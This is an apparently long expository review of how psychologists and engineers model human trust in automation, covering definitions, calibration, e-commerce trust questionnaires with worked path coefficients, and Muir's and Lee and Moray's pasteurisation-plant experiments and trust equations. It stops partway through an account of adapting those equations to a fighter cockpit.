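# Psychological models of human trust in automation and engineering approaches to trust

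## What trust in automation means and what engineers need from it

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, at first mostly in industrial plants and cockpits, and later in online shops, cars, robots and AI systems. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, defines automation broadly as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Psychologists mostly want to explain how trust forms and changes, while engineers want a system whose behavior leads people to leave it in charge when they should and take over otherwise.

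When an automated navigation system is holding a ship's course, the officer on the bridge can leave it in charge, or can check its position against other evidence and take the helm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left the system in charge. It had malfunctioned, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People also err in the other direction: operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

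Such cases involve four things that are easy to confuse. Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs the task, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is the officer's attitude. Reliance is the officer's observable behavior, in this case leaving the system in control. The outcome is the grounding or the safe arrival. None of these guarantees the others. An officer who relies on a broken system may still reach port because nothing was in the way, so a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision. An overworked officer may rely on the system without trusting it, because nobody else is free to steer. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) separates similar steps when it sorts the ways of measuring trust. It treats the outcome as a joint product of the system's accuracy and the user's trust, and the outcome then affects later trust.

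### Two definitions of trust

Researchers mostly cite one of two definitions of trust. One comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about trust between people at work, not trust in machines. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. In this model, trust is the willingness to take a risk, and actually taking the risk is a result of trust.

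Trust in this sense differs from both cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. The employee perceives little risk, so the cooperation doesn't require trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring it. Both distinctions carry over fairly easily to machines. A pilot may run the autopilot because the airline's rules require it, and an alarm that sounds every time it rains is predictable but useless as a warning.

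In Lee and See's definition, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them get what they want when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Lee and See borrow a model from the psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model and reliance is the behaviour. They separate the two because reliance also depends on workload, the effort of engaging the automation, and self-confidence, which is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have time to engage it. A researcher who defined trust as the behaviour would mistake the effects of these other factors for differences in trust.

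The definitions are closely related. *Trust Us*, which sets out to reconcile them, treats trust as an intention as the result of weighing trust as an attitude against perceived risk. For example, a driver might use a self-parking system in an empty car park but refuse to use it beside an expensive sports car, even though their opinion of the system is the same. However, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, point out that results are hard to compare when studies start from different definitions, and that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention. Lee and See's definition is useful to designers because it separates the attitude they need to influence from the behaviour they need to observe.

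People trust one another partly for loyalty and good will. This part of trust does not transfer well to machines, which have no intentions of their own, though they embody those of their designers. Mayer and colleagues had based trust on the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See instead use performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). An interface could show all three kinds of information.

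Neither definition explains why two people trust the same machine differently. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's article and divided the variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, shaped by culture, age and personality. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as task difficulty, workload, the organisation and the person's mood. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes it as hard to observe and able to change fast. Learned trust comes from experience. *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) describes how Hoff and Bashir split this layer into what a person has picked up before first using the system, such as its reputation and experience with similar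 systems, and what they learn while working with it.

A designer can influence some of these layers much more than others. An interface can't change an operator's upbringing, but what the operator learns during use depends on what the machine does from minute to minute. The difficulty of the task also matters, because people judge a system more harshly for failing at an easy task than at a hard one.

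### Misuse, disuse, abuse and calibration

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so some inappropriate reliance originates in decisions made before anyone operates the system.

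False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because the designer ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the healthy hours. Over a thousand hours, it will sound correctly about once and falsely about ten times. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm may be taking a serious risk but has not misjudged how often it is right, so persuading the operator to trust it more would be the wrong fix.

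Trust calibration is the business of bringing trust into line with trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust above what the machine's performance warrants, and it can lead to misuse. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short and can lead to disuse. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, write the target as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, trust is appropriate when

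T(human, agent) = TW(agent)

where T is the human's belief about how trustworthy the agent is and TW is how trustworthy it actually is. The equation is tidy, but the two sides rarely come in the same units. A trust rating of five out of seven and a reliability of 80% have no obvious exchange rate, and Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that researchers can match them directly. One way round this is to vary the machine's reliability and look at whether trust moves in the same direction. That is easier, but trust can rise when it should and still be far too low.

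A person's level of trust can also match a system's average capability but be wrong in nearly every situation. For example, if a navigation system is excellent in open water but poor near the coast, an officer who trusts it moderately everywhere will trust it too little in open water and too much near the coast. Lee and See argue that trust should follow the particular function in use and the current conditions, which they call specificity. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

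Calibration also has to happen within a feedback loop, because people learn what a machine can do largely by relying on it. Someone who does not trust it will not use it, so they will see little of its work and have no reason to change their mind. The effect is stronger for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because the operator can watch it work only while it is in control. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust might lead one person to use the automation and another to stay with manual control, and that the first person's trust then grows while the second's may decline.

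### Three ways of measuring trust

Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate it in a questionnaire, watching what they do, or recording signals from their bodies. Stites and colleagues note that ratings interrupt the task and make people self-conscious about their trust. Someone who thinks highly of the machine and someone who does not can behave identically, for example by having the same rate of compliance (the form of reliance in which a person accepts a particular recommendation). Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without asking questions, but a change in heart rate may reflect stress or workload instead of trust.

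Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust published between 2012 and mid-2022. Nearly 40% of the papers compared people's stated trust with the system's capabilities, about 26% used people's behaviour, and nearly 20% combined stated trust and behaviour. People's stated trust sometimes doesn't match their behaviour.

Bodily measures of trust are the least settled. Stites and colleagues recorded people's brain activity with electrodes while they watched a simulated machine-learning algorithm perform a simple letter-identification task with either 60% or 90% accuracy. The researchers predicted that an early brain response to the algorithm's errors would differ between the two conditions, but it did not. A later response was larger when the more reliable algorithm made an error, but it correlated with people's trust ratings in only one condition. No known brain response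 is specific to trust in automation, so researchers have to rely on responses to errors and surprises.

### Latent variables and planning with hidden information

No instrument measures trust directly, so modellers treat it as a latent variable, a quantity they cannot observe and must infer from things they can. Mathematical ability is another example. Examiners infer it from marks, which also depend on sleep, luck and the choice of questions. Modellers infer trust from ratings, button presses and glances at a display, which also depend on things other than trust.

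Engineers have a standard method for acting sensibly when something important is hidden. It is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, illustrate it with an unmanned vehicle that leads a small convoy through a road network while a hostile pursuer hunts for it. A POMDP has these ingredients:

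- **States** are the possible situations, here the positions of the vehicle and the pursuer. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.
- **Actions** are the available choices: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- **Observations** are the clues. Sensors along the roads cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms.
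- **Reward** is a score for what happens. Reaching the exit quickly scores well and meeting the pursuer scores very badly.
- **Belief** is a probability for each possible state, revised as clues come in.

The software revises the probabilities using Bayes' rule. Suppose the pursuer is equally likely to be on the north road or the south road, and a sensor on the north road sounds 80% of the time if the pursuer is there and 20% of the time if not. If the sensor sounds, the probability that the pursuer is on the north road becomes 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. If it stays silent, the same rule gives 0.2. Between clues, the software also adjusts the probabilities to allow for the pursuer's movement.

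A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief so as to earn the highest reward on average over time. Engineers usually have to approximate it. Even so, the method can handle a trade-off that a simpler planner would not. For example, the best plan may be to take a slow road first, because it helps locate the pursuer, before heading for the exit.

A person's trust can replace the pursuer's position in this method. The machine's actions raise or lower trust, the person's interventions serve as observations, and the reward comes from finishing the job safely. But someone has to supply numbers for how far trust moves after each action and how likely a person at each level of trust is to step in. A diagram of boxes and arrows does not contain those numbers, however good the psychology behind it.

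### Assurances and the gap

The convoy vehicle also has a human supervisor, who can approve or reject its plans but does not know in detail how it works. Israelsen and Ahmed use the term "assurance" for anything about the vehicle that raises or lowers the supervisor's trust. They focus on assurances designed to affect trust, which they sort into seven classes by how much the machine's core functions depend on them. The vehicle might display its estimated chance of escape, explain why it turned left, or report that the sensor data don't match any of its predictions. That last report should often lower the supervisor's trust, which would make it a good assurance.

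Engineers who verify and certify systems already used the word "assurance" for structured evidence, such as a formal proof, that a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call this a hard assurance. It is meant for certifiers, and ordinary users could seldom make sense of it. Soft assurances are meant to affect users' trust and what they do as a result. A developer could in principle translate a proof into terms that a user understands, but a supervisor cannot decide from the proof alone whether to intervene in the next ten seconds.

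Israelsen and Ahmed found that researchers in e-commerce, automation and human-robot interaction had studied trust explicitly, but had concentrated on cognitive and psychological models rather than on behaviours or algorithms that designers could use as assurances. Researchers in other fields had explored how to design assurances but had connected them to trust only informally, so nobody could say how well the assurances would work on users. Five years later, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues still described models of trust as primarily conceptual, with components that are often hard to measure.

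Lee and See's review recommends giving operators information about the automation's performance, process and purpose, in a form that suits the way people come to trust. That advice is sensible, but it leaves open which facts to show, when, and to whom. A reasonable-looking choice can fail. Stites and colleagues told some of their participants in advance about a bias in the algorithm, and it made no difference to their trust ratings. So for each model, from questionnaires about web shops to robots that plan around a person's trust, the practical question is what a designer would have to build if the model is right.

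## Trust in online sellers: a model built from questionnaires

Online shoppers have to pay a stranger for goods they have not seen, and hand over a card number and a home address. In the early years of online shopping, many people would not do this. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, 2004) cites a survey in which 49% of online buyers had used the web for more than two years before their first purchase. Buying from a respectable shop also carried some risk. *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (Gefen, Karahanna and Straub, 2003) gives the example of Amazon, which had shared its database of customer activity, a legal practice that customers had reason to dislike.

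Business school researchers relied mostly on questionnaires to build models of why people trust sellers they have never met. Israelsen and Ahmed later adapted one of these models to robots and other autonomous machines.

### McKnight and Chervany's typology

In *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships*, McKnight and Chervany (2001) complained that every discipline defined trust differently, which made results hard to compare. They kept most of the definitions and sorted them into four components, each with its own parts.

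| Component | Parts | What a buyer might think |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | Faith in humanity; trusting stance | "Most people are honest." "I give people the benefit of the doubt." |
| Institution-based trust | Structural assurance; situational normality | "The law protects me if this goes wrong." "This checkout looks like every other checkout." |
| Trusting beliefs | Competence; benevolence; integrity; predictability | "This shop knows its trade, cares about its customers, keeps its word and is consistent." |
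| Trusting intentions | Willingness to depend; subjective probability of depending | "I would be willing to order here." "I will probably order here." |

Institution-based trust is trust in the setting, so a buyer can have it before knowing anything about the seller. Structural assurance is the belief that guarantees, laws and other safety nets are in place. Situational normality is the sense that things are as they ought to be. Gefen and colleagues compare it to a high-street shop that looks like a shop and has sales staff who look like sales staff.

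Factors higher in the table influence those lower down. Someone who expects well of people in general is more likely to feel safe on the web and to believe that a particular shop is trustworthy. Feeling safe on the web also makes that belief more likely. Beliefs about the shop lead to an intention to deal with it, and the intention leads to buying, giving out personal details or acting on the shop's advice. In theory, a buyer's general disposition matters most when they have no other information, and less once they have dealt with the shop.

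The typology also shows that researchers were using the word "trust" for different things. Mayer and colleagues use it for a willingness to be vulnerable, which belongs in the bottom row. Gefen and colleagues use it for the beliefs in the row above, and call the bottom row intended use.

*Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2002) turned the typology into a questionnaire with 16 separately measured parts and tested it using a hypothetical legal advice website. The answers supported treating trust as several related things instead of one.

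### How questionnaire answers become path coefficients

Gefen and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 400 students at an American business school and kept the answers of the 213 who had bought books or CDs online. Each student rated statements about the last such shop they had used, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about trust, such as that the shop was honest or cared about its customers. Others were about possible causes of trust: structural assurance, situational normality, familiarity with the shop, and the belief that the shop had nothing to gain by cheating. The researchers also asked how useful and how easy to use the site was, because those beliefs are the core of the technology acceptance model (the "TAM" of their title), a standard account of why people take up new software.

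The average trust score was 3.15, below the neutral point of 4. All of these students had bought something from the shop they were rating, so they had evidently relied on it without trusting it very much.

The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a statistical model with two layers. One layer connects the answers to the latent variables behind them:

answer = loading × latent variable + error

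A loading measures how closely answers to a statement follow the latent variable. The statement that the shop was honest had a loading of 0.85 on trust. Squaring that gives 0.72, so trust accounts for about 72% of the variation in answers to that statement. The statement that the shop knew its market had a loading of 0.70, so trust accounts for about 49% of the variation in its answers. The rest of the variation is error, which includes anything particular to a statement's wording.

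The other layer connects the latent variables to one another. For trust, the fitted equation was:

trust = 0.37 × structural assurance + 0.33 × situational normality + 0.18 × nothing to gain by cheating − 0.01 × familiarity + a contribution from ease of use + error

The numbers are path coefficients. Software chooses them, together with the loadings, to best reproduce the correlations among all the answers. The causes in this equation accounted for 59% of the variation in trust. A similar equation for intended use had a coefficient of 0.26 for trust and 0.40 for usefulness.

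Structural assurance and familiarity had almost identical correlations with trust, 0.49 and 0.48, but their path coefficients were 0.37 and −0.01. The difference arises because students who knew a shop well also tended to find it normal and easy to use. Familiarity had a correlation of 0.56 with situational normality, which had a path coefficient of 0.33 to trust, so situational normality accounts for 0.18 of familiarity's 0.48 (0.56 × 0.33). Structural assurance accounts for another 0.12 (0.32 × 0.37) and ease of use for most of the rest, leaving almost nothing for familiarity itself. When Gefen and colleagues refitted the model with only familiarity, trust and intended use, the path coefficient from familiarity to trust rose to 0.49.

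A coefficient depends on which other variables the researcher included and which statements they kept. Gefen and colleagues dropped several statements that overlapped too much with others, including the explicit statement that the shop was trustworthy. When they reran the analysis with all the statements restored, the same paths were significant.

### One coefficient, worked through

The largest coefficient is the 0.37 from structural assurance to trust. It is measured in standard deviations, so a student whose sense of structural assurance is one standard deviation higher should have trust 0.37 standard deviations higher, if the other causes are equal. Both scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so a difference of 1.21 points in structural assurance goes with about 0.45 points of trust (0.37 × 1.21). The effect on intended use is smaller, about 0.10 standard deviations (0.37 × 0.26),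 or 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, not counting a further route through usefulness.

To gain that 0.45 points of trust, a shop's owner would have to raise customers' sense of structural assurance by 1.21 points. The owner can't tell from the model what change to the page would do this.

The questionnaire's statements mention real features, but the ratings measure how safe the students felt and how they explained that feeling. The students rated how far they felt safe because the shop provided a toll-free telephone number, because of its written guarantees, or because the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, would protect them. A shop could print its number on every page and still score badly because nobody noticed it, or because nobody expected an answer. The coefficient starts from the feeling of safety, so a designer still has to find out which features produce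 it.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The students answered everything in one sitting, and Gefen and colleagues acknowledge that only theory supports a causal reading. Students may have felt protected by a shop's guarantees because they already trusted the shop. If so, a better guarantee might do little to increase trust.

### Do seals and guarantees work?

Writers on e-commerce did suggest steps a seller could take to build trust. McKnight and Chervany called them web vendor interventions, and Corritore and colleagues wrote of "trust cues". The usual suggestions are seals of approval from outside bodies, guarantees, privacy notices and contact details. Gefen and colleagues recommend several of these and also advise sellers to find out what customers regard as a typical site, by studying successful competitors or running focus groups. In the terms used for trust in machines,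 all of these are assurances.

Only an experiment can show whether adding a cue changes trust. Gefen's 1997 doctoral dissertation reported an experiment in which a toll-free number raised trust in a website. Most researchers who studied seals had instead compared people who noticed a seal with people who did not. This is weak evidence, because people who look for seals may differ in other ways.

McKnight and colleagues ran a more direct test with 343 students at three American universities. Each student imagined that their air conditioner was broken, their landlord would not fix it, and a friend had mentioned LegalAdvice.com, a website the researchers had built for the study. The researchers randomly chose some students to read that a law firm rated among the top 50 in the country ran the site, while the others read nothing about its reputation. They also randomly assigned which seal students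 heard about. Some heard that the site carried a seal from TRUSTe, which certifies privacy policies, some heard that it carried one from the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, and some heard nothing about a seal. The students rated their trust before and after looking up the answer to their problem on the site, where any seal they had heard about appeared on every screen.

Neither seal had a significant effect at either point, and the estimates after the visit were slightly negative. Of the students who saw each seal, 83% correctly remembered it, so most had not overlooked it. But many didn't know what the TRUSTe seal meant, and a good number suspected that the site was only trying to look as if it protected their privacy. The students' opinion of lawyers may have counted against the lawyers' seal. Little more than a hundred students saw each seal, so the experiment could have missed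 a small benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a prominent seal reliably wins trust.

The sentence about the law firm raised trusting beliefs, with a coefficient of 0.13 before the visit and 0.14 after it. Although these coefficients are much smaller than 0.37, half the students read the sentence and half did not, so the difference between the two groups is twice the coefficient, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. This result is also far more useful to a designer than the 0.37, because it measures the effect of a specific change that anyone could copy.

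The largest coefficient in the study was 0.68, from the perceived quality of the site to trusting beliefs, and McKnight and colleagues conclude that a good site builds trust better than seals or a reputation do. But every student saw the same site, apart from the seals, so the coefficient shows that students who liked the pages more also trusted the business more. It does not estimate how much a redesign would increase trust, because the study did not vary the layout.

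### Trust that the seller has not earned

Students who read about the top-50 law firm trusted the website more than students who did not, although both groups judged the same site with the same legal advice. Reputation therefore raised trust without any change in trustworthiness. The experiment shows that an unverified sentence can raise trust, and a dishonest seller can write that sentence as easily as an honest one. However, McKnight and colleagues did not set out to study deception and never compared good advice with bad, so the experiment does not establish that people would be deceived by a dishonest adviser.

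Some cues are harder to abuse. A binding guarantee costs a dishonest seller more than an honest one, and a seal programme that punishes members for breaking its rules gives them a reason to follow them. Such cues can raise sellers' trustworthiness as well as buyers' trust, while a seal whose rules nobody enforces can affect only trust.

Most of the early researchers wrote little about the difference, because they aimed to get hesitant people to buy. Gefen and colleagues note that the shops in their survey happened to be trustworthy, and that familiarity with a bad shop would probably reduce trust. More recent researchers have questioned the aim of getting hesitant people to buy. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that the highest trust score is not the best one. Their nine-item questionnaire still covers competence, benevolence and structural assurance,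 along with perceived risk. They surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police work and 227 about biometric payment, and worked out which scores corresponded to descriptions such as "I mostly trust it". They regard moderate to high trust as healthy and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust.

That is a sensible warning sign, but the respondents judged hypothetical systems from videos under four minutes long, so there was no performance to compare their trust with.

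### The typology applied to machines

Israelsen and Ahmed kept all four components of McKnight and Chervany's typology but changed the object of trust from a person or a shop to an autonomous machine. Disposition to trust becomes a general tendency to depend on such machines. Institution-based trust includes the belief that suitable regulations are in place. Trusting beliefs are about whether a particular machine has qualities that will benefit the user. Trusting intentions are a willingness to depend on that machine without controlling its every action.

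A designer could in principle aim an assurance at any part of the typology, but Israelsen and Ahmed concentrate on competence, predictability and situational normality. They probably set the other parts aside because a machine can do little about a user's disposition or about structural assurance, which depends on regulators and courts, and because trusting intentions are mostly a consequence of the other components. Gefen and colleagues had already excluded trust in technology from their own definition because a technology has neither benevolence nor integrity. Beltrão and colleagues keep benevolence by redefining it as whether the designers built the system to support its users, but that is a fact about the designers, which a vehicle cannot demonstrate while driving.

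A machine can provide evidence about the remaining three as it works. For the convoy vehicle, the estimated chance of escape bears on competence, the explanation of a turn on predictability, and the report of unexpected sensor data on situational normality. Situational normality has a somewhat different meaning here than for a web shop. Even a dishonest shop can seem normal by copying the look of other shops. A supervisor needs to know whether road conditions are normal for the vehicle, so the vehicle will sometimes need to report that they are not.

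The coefficients were not carried over. The 0.37 came from students rating bookshops, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a supervisor watching a convoy. Even a reliable figure for reported trust might not predict what people do. Israelsen and Ahmed cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to calibrate users' behaviour, such as approving or rejecting a plan, because designers can observe it directly.

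## A simulated juice plant: trust as an equation over time

The students in Gefen and colleagues' survey rated a bookshop only once, so the survey couldn't show how their trust changed over time. To measure such changes, researchers need people to work for hours with a machine that fails at planned times, and to rate their trust after each period of work. Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee did this with a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant.

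In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir's version of the plant. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a three-way valve. If the milk is between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, the valve sends it to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk recirculates. The operator manages a pump and the heater to try to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. An automatic controller can run the pump, or the operator can switch to manual and type in a target. The time spent in automatic mode directly measures reliance, which researchers can compare with the operator's ratings of trust.

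### Muir's three expectations

Muir began with theories of trust between people. She adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that trust consists of three expectations. The first, persistence, is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. A plant operator, for example, assumes that heat and flow will obey the same laws tomorrow. The second, technically competent performance, is the expectation that the machine will do its job properly. The third, fiduciary responsibility, is the expectation that a party with more knowledge or power will use it for the other's benefit, which matters when a machine has information that its operator lacks.

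In its simplest form, Muir's model adds the three together. But one expectation may matter more than another, and they may interact, so Muir also proposed a regression:

trust = B0 + B1 × persistence + B2 × competence + B3 × responsibility + B4 × persistence × competence + B5 × persistence × responsibility + B6 × competence × responsibility + B7 × persistence × competence × responsibility

B0 is a baseline, and B1 to B3 are the weights of the separate expectations. The other coefficients allow one expectation to change the effect of another. Suppose an operator scores each expectation from 0 to 1, and gives 1 for persistence, 0.9 for competence, and 0 for responsibility because the manufacturer conceals faults. The average is 0.63, but if only the last term counts, trust is 0, because that term multiplies the three scores together. Muir offered the regression only as a hypothesis.

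Muir also wanted to explain how trust develops. Rempel and colleagues had studied long relationships between people and argued that trust passes through three stages. People first judge whether a partner's acts are predictable, then whether the partner has a dependable character, and finally they have faith, which goes beyond the evidence to situations that have not come up yet. Muir combined these stages with Barber's expectations. An operator's expectation of competence would begin as a belief that the pump behaves predictably, become a belief that it is dependable by nature, and end as confidence that it will stay dependable.

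### What the pump experiments found

Muir and Moray tested these ideas in two experiments, published in 1996, that varied the quality of the pump's control and display. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the pump was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

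These results imply a trade-off for designers. If a display shows a harmless wobble in the pump, operators may trust the pump less than it deserves. Hiding the wobble will keep trust high, but operators who trust the pump also check it less often, so they may be slow to notice a serious fault.

The stages of trust appeared in the reverse of the order Muir had expected. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. A plausible explanation is that a new operator has no record to go on and has to take the machine on faith. However, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor. Jieun Lee, who led the replication, reports that dependability was generally the best predictor in a version with 12 male students, another with engineering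 students of both sexes, and a related experiment in a driving simulator.

Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. That may be right, but the samples are small, and people who rate a pump as dependable will tend to rate it as predictable too. When ratings are closely related, a few people can change which one is the best predictor. The finding that trust follows competence seems much safer than any claim about the order of the stages.

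Thomas Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, tried to connect the words in Muir and Moray's questionnaire to properties an engineer could measure. He pairs predictability with understandability, because users can predict a machine if they understand how it works, and says that faith grows partly from knowing what the machine is set to do next. A designer can support both kinds of knowledge, for instance by displaying the pump's next planned setting. Sheridan admits that the pairs may not match exactly, and his paper has no data to test them.

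### Lee and Moray's trust equation

Lee and Moray (1992) used a version of the plant that processed orange juice to study how trust changes after a fault. Each participant ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. In some trials, the researchers introduced a fault that made the system deliver something other than what the participant had set.

A regression showed that trust depended on the plant's performance and on whether there was a fault. But an ordinary regression treats each trial as if the operator had forgotten the one before. Lee and Moray therefore fitted a time-series equation:

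T(t) = φ1T(t−1) + A1P(t) + A1φ2P(t−1) + A2F(t) + A2φ3F(t−1) + a(t)

The terms are as follows:

- T(t) is trust after trial t, and φ1T(t−1) is the part that carries over from the previous trial.
- P(t) is the performance of the whole system, operator included, as a percentage. A1 is its weight.
- F(t) is the size of the fault, with weight A2. It is zero when there is no fault.
- A1φ2P(t−1) and A2φ3F(t−1) adjust for performance and faults in the previous trial.
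- a(t) is random noise, which covers everything else that affected the rating.

The fitted values appear in a US Air Force report by Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. They are φ1 = 0.570, A1 = 0.062, φ2 = −0.210, A2 = −0.740 and φ3 = −0.400. Faults came in four sizes, coded 1 to 4, which made the system miss the operator's setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.

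Suppose performance has been steady at 80% with no faults. Without noise, the equation settles at a trust of 9.1. Then a fault of size 4 occurs for one trial and performance drops to 60%. The coefficients are the fitted ones, but the performance figures are illustrative.

| Trial | Fault size | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80% | 9.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 80% | 8.2 |
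| 3 | 0 | 80% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 80% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 8.9 |

In trial 1, the operator carries over 5.19 points of trust (0.57 × 9.11). Current performance adds 3.72 (0.062 × 60), the adjustment for earlier performance subtracts 1.04, and the fault subtracts 2.96 (0.74 × 4), leaving trust at 4.91. In trial 2 the fault is gone, but the operator carries over only 2.80 points from the low rating. Most of the recovery comes from performance, and another 1.18 points come from the adjustment for the previous trial's fault. That adjustment is positive because carrying over the low rating would otherwise exaggerate how long the fault affects trust.

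If the fault continues instead, trust keeps falling. With performance held at 80%, a fault of size 4 lowers trust by 3.0 points in the first trial and eventually by 4.1. Researchers call this gradual decline and recovery the inertia of trust. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding performance and faults from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, so the previous rating already reflects whatever the operator remembers of them.

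The equation predicts that perfect performance with no faults would push trust to 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. It also predicts that trust always returns to its old level once performance and faults do, because a past fault affects later ratings only through an effect that fades. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that trust in the experiment itself did not fully recover when the pump's controller improved. So the equation describes the first few trials after a fault reasonably well but predicts lasting damage poorly. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that nobody has explained why these influences should simply add up.

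The equation's inputs make it hard to use for design. In the equation, trust rises when performance improves and faults disappear, but engineers were already trying to achieve that, and they can't simply choose to stop a pump from failing. A designer could use the equation to predict that an operator will be wary for a few trials after a fault, but not to predict whether a different display would help, because it has no term for what the operator sees.

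### When operators trust themselves more

Trust alone did not explain when operators switched to manual control. An operator may think a controller is mediocre and still use it because they expect to do worse themselves. In a later study (1994), Lee and Moray therefore also asked operators about their self-confidence. Operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

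Their equation for this, in simplified notation, is:

use of automation now = φ × previous use + A × (trust − self-confidence) + B × individual bias + noise

The term for previous use reflects operators' tendency to stay in the mode they are already in. Individual bias is a person's standing preference for automatic or manual control. John Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that a time-series model with these terms accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults repeated the result, and the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

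Operators switched abruptly between manual and automatic control and seldom used both in the same trial, so an S-shaped curve describes how use depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence better than a straight line does. When Gao and Lee fitted such a curve to their own simulated operators, who had a slight bias towards automation, the probability of automatic control was about 61% when trust equalled self-confidence. With both on a scale from roughly 0 to 1, it rose to 95% when trust was 0.5 higher and fell to 11% when it was 0.5 lower. A small change in trust can therefore have a large effect on use when an operator is close to undecided, but it has almost no effect otherwise.

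An operator may reject a good controller because they trust it too little, or because they overestimate their own skill. More evidence about the controller won't necessarily correct that overestimate. A designer could instead show operators their own results beside the controller's, under similar conditions. Lee and Moray's experiments did not test such a display, but their findings suggest that it is worth testing.

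### An attempt to use the equations in a cockpit

Raeth and Reising tried to adapt the two equations to run on a fighter aircraft. They wanted an onboard assistant to estimate how much the pilot trusted it and, from that, how much work the pilot was willing to hand over. The assistant could then take on tasks without asking permission each time.

The plant equations did not cover what happens in combat, so Raeth and Reising had to fill the gaps:

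- Lee and Moray's largest fault was 35%. Raeth and Reising added a fifth size to stand for total failure, and John Lee told them that 45% would be a more likely value for it.
- Nobody had measured the pilots' self-confidence. They set it to 100 minus the percentage of danger, although they mention a Hollywood stunt performer who felt calm only when doing something dangerous.
- Lee and Moray's data came at six-minute intervals, and the simulated mission advanced in steps of 12 seconds. With a carry-over of 0.57 per step, half of a loss of trust fades in about seven minutes in the plant and in about 15 seconds in the aircraft.
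- To give pilots a longer memory, they replaced the previous value with a weighted average of many earlier ones, even though Lee and Moray had found no sign that operators used them.

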